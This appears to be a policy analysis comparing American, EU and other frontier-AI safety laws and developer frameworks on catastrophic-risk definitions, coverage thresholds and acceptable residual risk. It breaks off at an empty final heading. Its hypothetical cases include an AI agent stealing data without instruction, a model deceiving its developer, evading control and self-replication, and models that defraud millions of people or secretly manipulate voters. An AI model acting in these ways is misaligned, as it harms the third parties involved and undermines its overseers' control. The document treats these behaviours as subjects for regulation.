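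Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her opening proposal was nearly a copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) calls the outcome a compromise that replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions.

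Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses California's definition but puts the exclusion for equity in a separate section. Hochul's complaint about specificity is a better argument against the original Act's duties, such as its ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk", than against its definition of harm, which already included numbers.

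### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the damage figure at $1 billion, although press coverage has given it as $1 million. The routes and the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and other software are the same, but the Illinois definitions omit California's exclusion for equity.

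Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and co-sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would replace much of the state legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' harm thresholds and single-incident rule but changes the weapons route by adding a "cyber weapon" to the CBRN list and replacing "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available".

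The first change restores part of what California removed. The federal definition could cover a gang's use of a model to build destructive software even if people direct the whole attack, though the bill's list of definitions does not define "cyber weapon". The second change removes the need to decide how much an expert knows. It could also cover help that is private but trivial, though the requirement of a material contribution to the harm should exclude most of that.

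The table compares the definitions and the developers that bear the fullest duties under each.

| Law | Harm | Routes | Covered models | Developers with the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting largely alone | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Any developer of a covered model |
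| RAISE Act, original version (New York, 2025) | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million; some models distilled from these | Those that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models |
| SB 53 (California, 2025), amended RAISE Act (New York, 2026) and SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading control | More than 10^26 operations | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
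| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Help that is not publicly available with CBRN or cyber weapons; otherwise nearly the same as SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

### Which developers are covered

The three state laws in force or due to take effect in January use the same two thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* concludes that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

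The count of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company that makes small adjustments to somebody else's frontier model is therefore not covered. New York's original Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, but the amended Act has no such rule. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

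The revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of a company's affiliates, so a laboratory cannot avoid it by being a small subsidiary of a large firm. California's committee first proposed a threshold of $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. The September analysis justifies the two tiers by the greater resources of large developers. Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford, but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue yet could train a model as powerful as any other and still have only the lighter duties.

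The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by also counting spending. A developer is "large" under the bill if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier in the table adds duties, including continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. A laboratory with no revenue would still be in neither tier.

### A definition made in secret

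A federal executive order of June 2026, by contrast, sets no fixed threshold. It invites companies to tell the government about "covered frontier models" before release, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as voluntary. Officials are to decide which models qualify through a "classified benchmarking process" that measures advanced cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

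Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the order puts the Secretary of War in charge of this decision, in consultation with other agencies, but does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The definition will apparently come from the classified process. Developers can discuss with the government whether a particular model is covered, but they have no public standard to check it against.

An advantage of this approach is that officials can test what a model does and change the standard as soon as attackers find a new use for a model. A small model with exceptional hacking ability could qualify. The secrecy is tolerable mainly because the scheme is voluntary. Secrecy would be much harder to defend in a law with fines, because a company could break the law with no way of knowing that it applied.

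### What fixed numbers gain and lose

SB 53's drafters wanted developers to know whether the law covered them. The July draft would have let California's attorney general revise the definition of a covered developer, but required the attorney general to consider whether a company could work out its status before training a model, how simple the question was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A company can estimate its computation in advance, as it can for the EU's threshold. Outsiders can verify revenue more easily than computation, at least for companies that publish accounts. The committee's staff wrote that the harm threshold was so high that the law would capture "only the most dire situations".

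The thresholds for harm are much harder to apply with certainty than the thresholds for coverage. When a developer assesses a new model, nobody can say whether a hypothetical attack would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion. In practice, the developer can use "more than $1 billion" only as a rough guide to how large a disaster to look for. The exact figure becomes useful after an event, when officials have to decide whether it counts as a catastrophe.

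Fixed numbers also go out of date. The working group had urged legislators to provide ways to change both the thresholds' values and what they measure. The September analysis acknowledged that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. Yet the final version of SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to revise coverage. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead make annual recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. The agencies in New York and Illinois can also recommend changes to their laws in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

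The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. When changing them, the official would have to aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and take account of improvements in efficiency. Those improvements, however, are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

Legislators knew that they might be leaving out dangerous models. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Waiting to cover such models was easier to justify under SB 1047, because covering a harmless model could have delayed its release. Under SB 53, covering a harmless model would mostly mean some paperwork for the company, so California could reasonably have set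 a lower threshold, or at least included a way to add a dangerous model without passing another law.

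## Which harms does one definition cover and another leave out?

The EU and American definitions both cover a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. They differ on fraud, political manipulation and the failure of many businesses at once. The table applies the definitions to six invented cases. In the first five, the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so its developer is subject to both sets of laws.

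A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must always assess the four risks the Code names. It must assess any other risk only if it concludes, after considering a longer list of examples, that the risk is systemic. The Code's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*.

| Case | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
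| A model gives a novice expert help with a deadly pathogen | Covered: a named risk in the Code | Covered by the weapons route, if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury |
| A model commits millions of small frauds that cost billions in total | Probably covered, as harmful manipulation or a threat to economic security | Probably not covered: the losses must come from a "single incident" |
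| A model secretly manipulates voters | Covered: a named risk in the Code | Not covered: no listed route fits |
| An agent breaks into one company and copies its data, injuring nobody | The theft is probably too small, but the loss of control behind it is a named risk | The theft is too small, but the ability behind it counts if it could do far more damage |
| Hundreds of lenders fail together because they rely on one model | Unclear: the risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities | Not covered: no listed route fits |
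| A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations gives the same help with a pathogen | Covered if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Not covered: it is not a "frontier model" |

### One incident or many small ones

Suppose a model working without supervision cheats 3 million people out of $800 each, for a total of $2.4 billion. That is more than twice the states' threshold, and their list of crimes includes theft by false pretence. They also count intangible property, which should include money in a bank account, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The difficulty is that the loss must arise from "a single incident". A state attorney general could argue that the incident was the one instruction that set off all 3 million conversations. That argument is weaker if the scheme ran for months and restarted several times.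 It fails if criminals supervised the model throughout, because theft counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

New York's original law would have allowed losses from separate incidents to be added together. The state limited the total to a single incident when it amended the law in 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

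The EU has no such rule and no minimum loss. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations through deception or personalised targeting. Its drafters probably had politics in mind, but a fraud on 3 million people fits the wording. If it doesn't, the Code's longer list of risks includes economic security. The developer could still object that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. That objection is reasonable if the fraud uses crude scam emails, which old models write well, but weak if it needs a model that can keep up a convincing phone call for an hour.

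The break-in is harder to classify because a minor event can still be evidence of a major risk. Under the state laws, copied customer records are unlikely to count as $1 billion in lost property, especially since the company still has the originals. But a developer that learns its agent broke into a company has some evidence of what the agent could do to a power grid. If a disaster on that scale is foreseeable and material, the developer has to assess it.

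A developer may not have to report a break-in by its AI agent under SB 53. The law requires reports of four kinds of event: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; death or injury from loss of control of the model; death or injury from tampering with or theft of the model; and deception of the developer by the model that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an agent steals from a third party without deceiving its developer, the theft fits none of these categories.

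The Code's entry on loss of control contains no casualty figure. It concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so an agent that steals data without being told to is direct evidence of that risk. If a criminal told the agent to steal the data, the relevant entry is the one on cyberattacks, which covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so a single theft probably would not qualify.

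Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the incident rules in SB 53 and the AI Act. They found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses. A hundred small thefts by the same model could therefore form a pattern that no single report would have to describe.

### Closed lists and open lists

The state laws cover only harms that follow one of the three routes, so they leave out any other harm, however large. Suppose a model runs thousands of fake accounts that persuade people in one region not to vote. The laws would not cover this harm, because the model has not built a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. If the campaign led to a riot that killed 60 people, the laws still would not cover the deaths, because incitement is not on the list.

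The Code's entry on manipulation, by contrast, refers to people who are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. Because the Code names manipulation explicitly, its signatories mostly don't have to decide whether political lies have the impact on the EU market that the AI Act requires. American legislators had some reason to leave manipulation out. A duty to assess political persuasion would probably draw a First Amendment challenge, and changed votes are much harder to count than deaths.

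The closed list also covers some dangers but leaves out similar ones. The states' entry on weapons requires the creation or release of a weapon, while the Code's covers "attacks or accidents". If a model gave a vaccine laboratory bad advice about containment and a virus escaped, only the Code's entry would clearly apply. A conventional bomb that killed 200 people would fall outside the states' entry, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code doesn't name conventional weapons either, but public security is one of its broad types of risk, so a developer could not ignore a model that made such attacks much easier.

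Suppose 300 lenders use one model to screen loan applications, and an update makes it misjudge borrowers. The lenders lose $4 billion between them and several collapse. The state laws do not cover this, because the model's error follows none of the routes. A fall in the lenders' share prices would not count towards New York's threshold either, because the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes lost equity value from property damage.

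The EU's texts can be read either way. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity". Under the Code, a cascade is a sign that a risk is systemic, and a model's number of business users is a possible source of risk. But these are only contributing factors, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could argue that the lenders would have failed together whichever model they shared, and that the danger came from the model's market share. A regulator could reply that lenders hand over such decisions only to a very capable model. That is plausible, but the regulator would need evidence about why the lenders chose this one.

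Hacker and colleagues call this kind of dependence a monoculture effect. They also describe a version in which several models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. Assessing each model separately could miss that version, since no developer can see how its rivals' models will fail. Of the six cases, the lenders' case is the closest to what bank regulators originally meant by systemic risk, but it is also the one where it is least certain whether the EU's definition applies.

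### What a model can do and how large it is

Under the state laws, only a frontier model can pose a catastrophic risk, so advice on a pathogen does not count as one if it comes from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy, legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". SB 53 encourages but does not require a frontier developer to report incidents that involve its smaller models.

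Under the EU's rules, computation creates only a presumption, so the rules can still cover the small model in the table, though in practice someone has to notice it. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as another ground. Normally, only the EU's rules cover models between the two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

That gap will affect fewer of the leading models as training runs grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The definition would still leave out a small model that has caught up through better training methods.

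The American definition, in SB 53, does not compare models with one another, so a risk stays covered however common it becomes. If every model on the market could give the same help with a pathogen by 2029, that help would still be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. As Hacker and colleagues read the AI Act, the danger would fall outside the Act's definition because it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The Code would still list the danger, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act.

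### Definitions outside the EU and the United States

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty "AI middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer of their own. The group includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. Seventeen define general-purpose AI or a part of it, such as generative AI. Fifteen of those identify the models by a written description, by the kind of content they produce, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger and let officials designate a model.

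South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, often called the AI Basic Act, legally requires both developers and deployers of AI to assess and manage risk. According to the survey, its provisions refer to general risk and to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but name no catastrophic danger such as biological weapons or loss of control. On that description, the failing lenders fit the Korean categories better than the American ones. A pathogen would have to be covered under public health, and a campaign to manipulate voters under fundamental rights.

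Korea's priorities are closer to the norm than California's. The survey counted how often provisions on risk assessment mention each danger, and one provision can mention several:

| Danger | Provisions |
|---|---|
| General or cross-cutting risk | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyberattacks | 21 |
| Democracy and manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 11 |
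| Concentration of power | 5 |

At least five of the eleven provisions on weapons are in EU instruments. Outside the EU, assessment duties mostly refer to effects on rights and society, in language taken from data protection law. These counts show what the drafters thought about, but they are a poor guide to legal force, since only 22 per cent of all the surveyed provisions are in binding law.

Several governments worry about loss of control, but the survey found four different approaches to it. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales, in Australia, asks about limits on self-replication and about switches that stop a system in real time. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's Code commits a developer not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The agent that stole data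 would raise concerns under all four, but a developer could not satisfy them all with one test, because they share no threshold or trigger.

Hardly anyone has made a specific official responsible for dependence on a few suppliers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has committed to monitoring partnerships between companies in the market for foundation models. It is the only competition authority with such a role in the provisions on risk assessment in the survey.

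### How broad should the category be?

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter are the clearest advocates of a narrow category. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy, they say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They expected hundreds of models to exceed the EU's threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add capability tests or make it easier for developers to contest their classification. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI.

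Their reasoning is partly legal, since they regard specificity as the core of the Act's definition. They were also worried about staffing. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that its experts were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of tracking frontier AI. A regulator that short of staff has to choose between examining a few dangerous models properly and examining many superficially.

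A short list also makes duties clearer, because a company facing a vague category cannot easily tell when it has done enough. Hacker and colleagues favour a broad category but report several criticisms of vague ones. Griffin argues that turning broad values into specific safety measures involves political choices and struggles for power. Palumbo asks how much political discretion legislators are handing over, and to whom. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario argue that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each use sound methods to identify systemic risks and still disagree, with no principled way to settle the disagreement.

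The last argument for a narrow category is that other laws deal with much of what it omits. Fraud, for example, is already a crime. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* contrasts the frontier laws with Colorado's 2024 act, which was aimed at AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh reply that a harm can be systemic without being sudden or spectacular. They would judge it by its scale, whether the damage to society exceeds the sum of the individual injuries, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it spreads through connections that make it hard to predict or contain. Discrimination can meet all of these tests. If employers, landlords and banks all rely on the same biased model, a person it marks down has nowhere else to apply for a job, a home or a loan. Their paper makes a similar case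 for mass-produced false information and for environmental damage, which builds up slowly without any single incident.

Concentration is the strongest argument for a broad definition. An anti-discrimination law can deal with a biased employer, but it makes nobody responsible for assessing what happens when 300 lenders depend on one model. The Code at least includes the concentration of power among the examples a developer must consider, while the state laws don't mention it.

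The states could keep their short list and still drop the single-incident rule. A developer must already assess whether its model could steal without supervision, and adding up the likely losses over a year would take little extra work. The case for adding discrimination to the frontier laws is weaker, because it depends largely on how an employer or a bank uses a model, which the developer often cannot see.

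### What happens to a harm outside the definition

The definition of risk limits which harms a company goes on to assess. The frameworks and risk summaries that SB 53 requires deal only with catastrophic risks. Under the Code, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, then analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable, so a risk it fails to identify never reaches the later steps. The Code's separate commitment on serious incidents may bring a missed harm to the AI Office's attention, but only after the harm has occurred.

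Closer checking does not address harms that a definition leaves out. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but National Law Review describes them as audits of compliance with the company's safety framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company has followed its framework even while its model cheats millions of people out of $800 each.

Suppose a model's expected harm is $100 million a year, with $60 million from risks inside the definition and $40 million from risks outside it. If checking leads the developer to halve the risks inside the definition, $70 million remains, and even eliminating them leaves $40 million. The remainder might be a little lower because some safeguards work on both kinds of risk. For example, software that stops a model from attacking a power grid may also stop it from robbing a small company, but these laws don't require the developer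 to find out whether it does.

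## Who decides how much residual risk is acceptable?

Under most of these laws, the developer decides how much risk of a legally defined harm may remain after safeguards. The developer must manage the risk and explain how, but the law sets no acceptable level of remaining risk.

### Two standards in the AI Act

The AI Act is more explicit about acceptable residual risk for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, than for the most capable models. Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, does not specify who judges this or what "acceptable" means. It does require the provider to eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", and to test the system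 against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The article sets no acceptable level of residual risk and doesn't require anyone to determine that the remaining risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commented that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. Under a literal reading, a developer that cut the chance of an epidemic from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11 would have mitigated the risk.

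The difference may arise because a high-risk system has an intended purpose. A company can weigh the errors of CV-sorting software against the job it does, but a general-purpose model has no single job. That is a reason not to set one acceptable level of risk for every model, but a poor reason to have no requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

The Commission's original proposal for Article 9(5) required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, objected that this left no room to consider cost, so a company could never tell when it had done enough and would stop at an arbitrary point without justifying it. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added considerations of reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits.

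The final text replaces "possible" with "technically feasible" but still doesn't mention cost. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads a cost limit into it: providers must keep reducing risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. This is a sensible way to apply the law, but the wording gives it only modest support, because a safeguard can be technically feasible and extremely expensive. The best support is in Article 9(4), which refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

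### The Code of Practice's procedure

Article 55 sets no standard for acceptable risk, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies one for developers that sign it. Signatories commit to developing, using or selling a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory makes this determination itself, using criteria that it has written and justified in its own framework. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply with Article 55 by adequate means of their own.

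The framework begins by dividing each risk into tiers, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. This means the developer defines the next tier before it has a model to sell that reaches it. The framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. Developers can use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four that the Code names.

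The developer also estimates how probable and severe the harm is. The Code allows it to express these estimates in figures or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

It then applies its criteria with a safety margin, a distance kept below the limit to allow for error. The margin must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, safeguards that users bypass or somebody switches off, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. It must also account for "under-elicitation", where testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify a size.

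If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. When it proceeds, its report to the AI Office must justify the decision, describe the margin and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

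### An example with invented scores

The tiers, scores and percentages in this example are invented. A developer tests its models on 100 laboratory problems that someone making a pathogen would have to solve.

| Tier | Score | What the model can do | The developer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 40 | Repeat textbook knowledge | Release |
| 2 | 40 to 69 | Help a trained biologist | Release with ordinary monitoring |
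| 3 | 70 to 89 | Guide a novice to a known pathogen | Release only if filters stop at least 90% of dangerous requests |
| 4 | 90 or more | Design new pathogens | Do not release |

A new model scores 61, which puts it in tier 2. But outside testers got an average of 6 points more from the developer's earlier models than its own staff did, and the developer expects better tools to add 5 points within a year. The adjusted score is 61 + 6 + 5 = 72, so the developer treats the model as tier 3.

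The developer's filters stop 93 of every 100 dangerous requests in trials. After past launches, users found tricks that got about 5 more through, so the developer counts on only 88, below its minimum of 90. It delays the release and improves the filters until they stop 97. Subtracting 5 again leaves 92, so it releases the model. It records that the justification for release would fail if a new trick let more than 10 requests in 100 through.

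Another developer could follow every step and release the same model immediately. If it allowed only 5 points in total for weak testing and better tools, the adjusted score would be 66, which would put the model in tier 2, where the filters aren't required. Whether the developer had complied with the Code would depend on whether 5 points was an "appropriate" margin.

The Code also lets the developer choose whether to set its limit by single requests or by determined attackers, and the two would require very different filters. If a filter stops 92 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who makes 50 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, has a better than 98 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

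### From reasonable care to the developer's own thresholds

American legislators first tried standards that a company could not set for itself. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. New York's original RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither bill set a numerical limit on risk, but under both a court could have found that a company's own limit was too lax.

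Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. American judges sometimes explain it by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. For example, a monitoring system might cost $20 million a year and halve the annual chance of a $5 billion disaster. If that chance was 1 in 100 without the system, the system prevents an average of $25 million in harm a year, and leaving it out looks negligent. At 1 in 1,000, it prevents an average of only $2.5 million a year, and leaving it out looks reasonable. Nobody can currently tell which of those chances is closer to the truth for a new model.

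That uncertainty partly supports Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity. A developer might not learn that it had failed to take reasonable care until a court ruled so, possibly after a disaster. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing about Europe, argue that a reasonableness standard makes companies give principled and open reasons for accepting a risk. A company that has to persuade a judge also has reason to ask what more it could have done.

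SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act dropped both standards and require large developers to write their own. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer's published framework in New York must cover how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies and reviews safeguards before deployment. These thresholds concern what a model can do, and the developer doesn't have to state how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. The developer must comply with its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

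The main case for this approach is that developers know their models better than legislators do, and a framework is easier to correct than a statute. But it also rewards vague promises. A company that promises to release only models whose filters stop at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests can break the law by releasing one that misses that figure, whereas a promise to make a "holistic" assessment is hard to break. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, part of OpenAI's defence was that its framework was ambiguous.

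### The developers' rules

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have a procedure for accepting residual risk. The rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI depend on judgement and do not include a maximum probability of disaster.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. The framework automatically counts a model's risk as acceptable if the model has reached none of these levels and none of the lower "tracked" levels that the company added in April 2026. Alert thresholds are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold.

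When a model has reached a capability level for misuse, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often related incidents have happened, and which models others have already released. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This test of misuse safeguards applies only to external deployment. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

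At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk, with oversight from a board committee (Samadi, 2026, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*). Before that, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical capability requires safeguards during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High standard as "super vague" because a reader can't tell what level of assurance would be enough.

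The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is for compliance with SB 53 and the EU's Code. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation and describes the company's approach there as "exploratory". The Code requires measurable tiers for the four risks it names, including manipulation, so the public version appears to fall short. OpenAI calls the public version a summary, and the full framework that goes to the AI Office may contain the missing tiers.

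Anthropic relies more on written argument. In Samadi's account of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must weigh the risks against the benefits. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report. If the argument depends mainly on marginal risk, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve it. Anthropic concedes that some dangerous capabilities have become harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments can be more subjective than it would like.

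All three companies therefore let competitors' actions influence how much risk they accept. OpenAI's version attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a similar one protects few people and may send customers to a less careful company. The Code itself exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download, which makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model.

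Small increases in risk accumulate. If ten releases in a row, by different companies, each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points over the one before, every company can truthfully report a low marginal risk. But together they have added 2 percentage points, or 1 chance in 50 every year. The first careless release also lowers the standard for everyone after it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk rules out a similar excuse, but the law doesn't stop developers from using it when they decide how much risk to accept.

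OpenAI avoids this problem in one case. When it judges whether a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so newer chatbots don't raise the baseline. The other developers could also use a fixed baseline when they judge residual risk. If they don't, Anthropic's extra approval is a useful check because it makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually.

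### A safety margin in practice

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how much a margin can matter. In August 2026, when preliminary test results were strong but inconclusive, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company had placed at that level.

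OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous ability in Astra, and it treated that as a reason to apply extra safeguards. Seven months earlier, it had taken the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex as a reason not to apply them. The approach to Astra is much closer to what the Code means by a safety margin, and it proved justified within weeks.

The rules were changing at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it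 needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI adopted these stricter practices voluntarily and could relax them again.

### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and British law

Regulators in some older industries put figures on residual risk. One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. For everyday use, engineers have a simpler benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. Across 100 reactors, that would allow about one such accident a century. The regulator works towards these goals, and a plant doesn't automatically lose its licence for missing one.

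In aviation, the usual figure is one in a billion. American and European regulators expect any failure of an airliner's systems that would be catastrophic to have a probability of no more than about 10^-9 per hour of flight. The figure came from accident records. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

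10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

British safety law combines numerical thresholds with a duty to reduce risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in normal circumstances, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is stricter than the American comparison of costs and benefits, because a $20 million precaution could be compulsory even if it prevented only $15 million in expected harm.

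The HSE has also proposed that the risk of a single industrial activity killing 50 or more people in one event is intolerable if it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53's definition of catastrophe starts at almost the same number of casualties, but the law sets no equivalent limit on probability.

### Could AI have a number?

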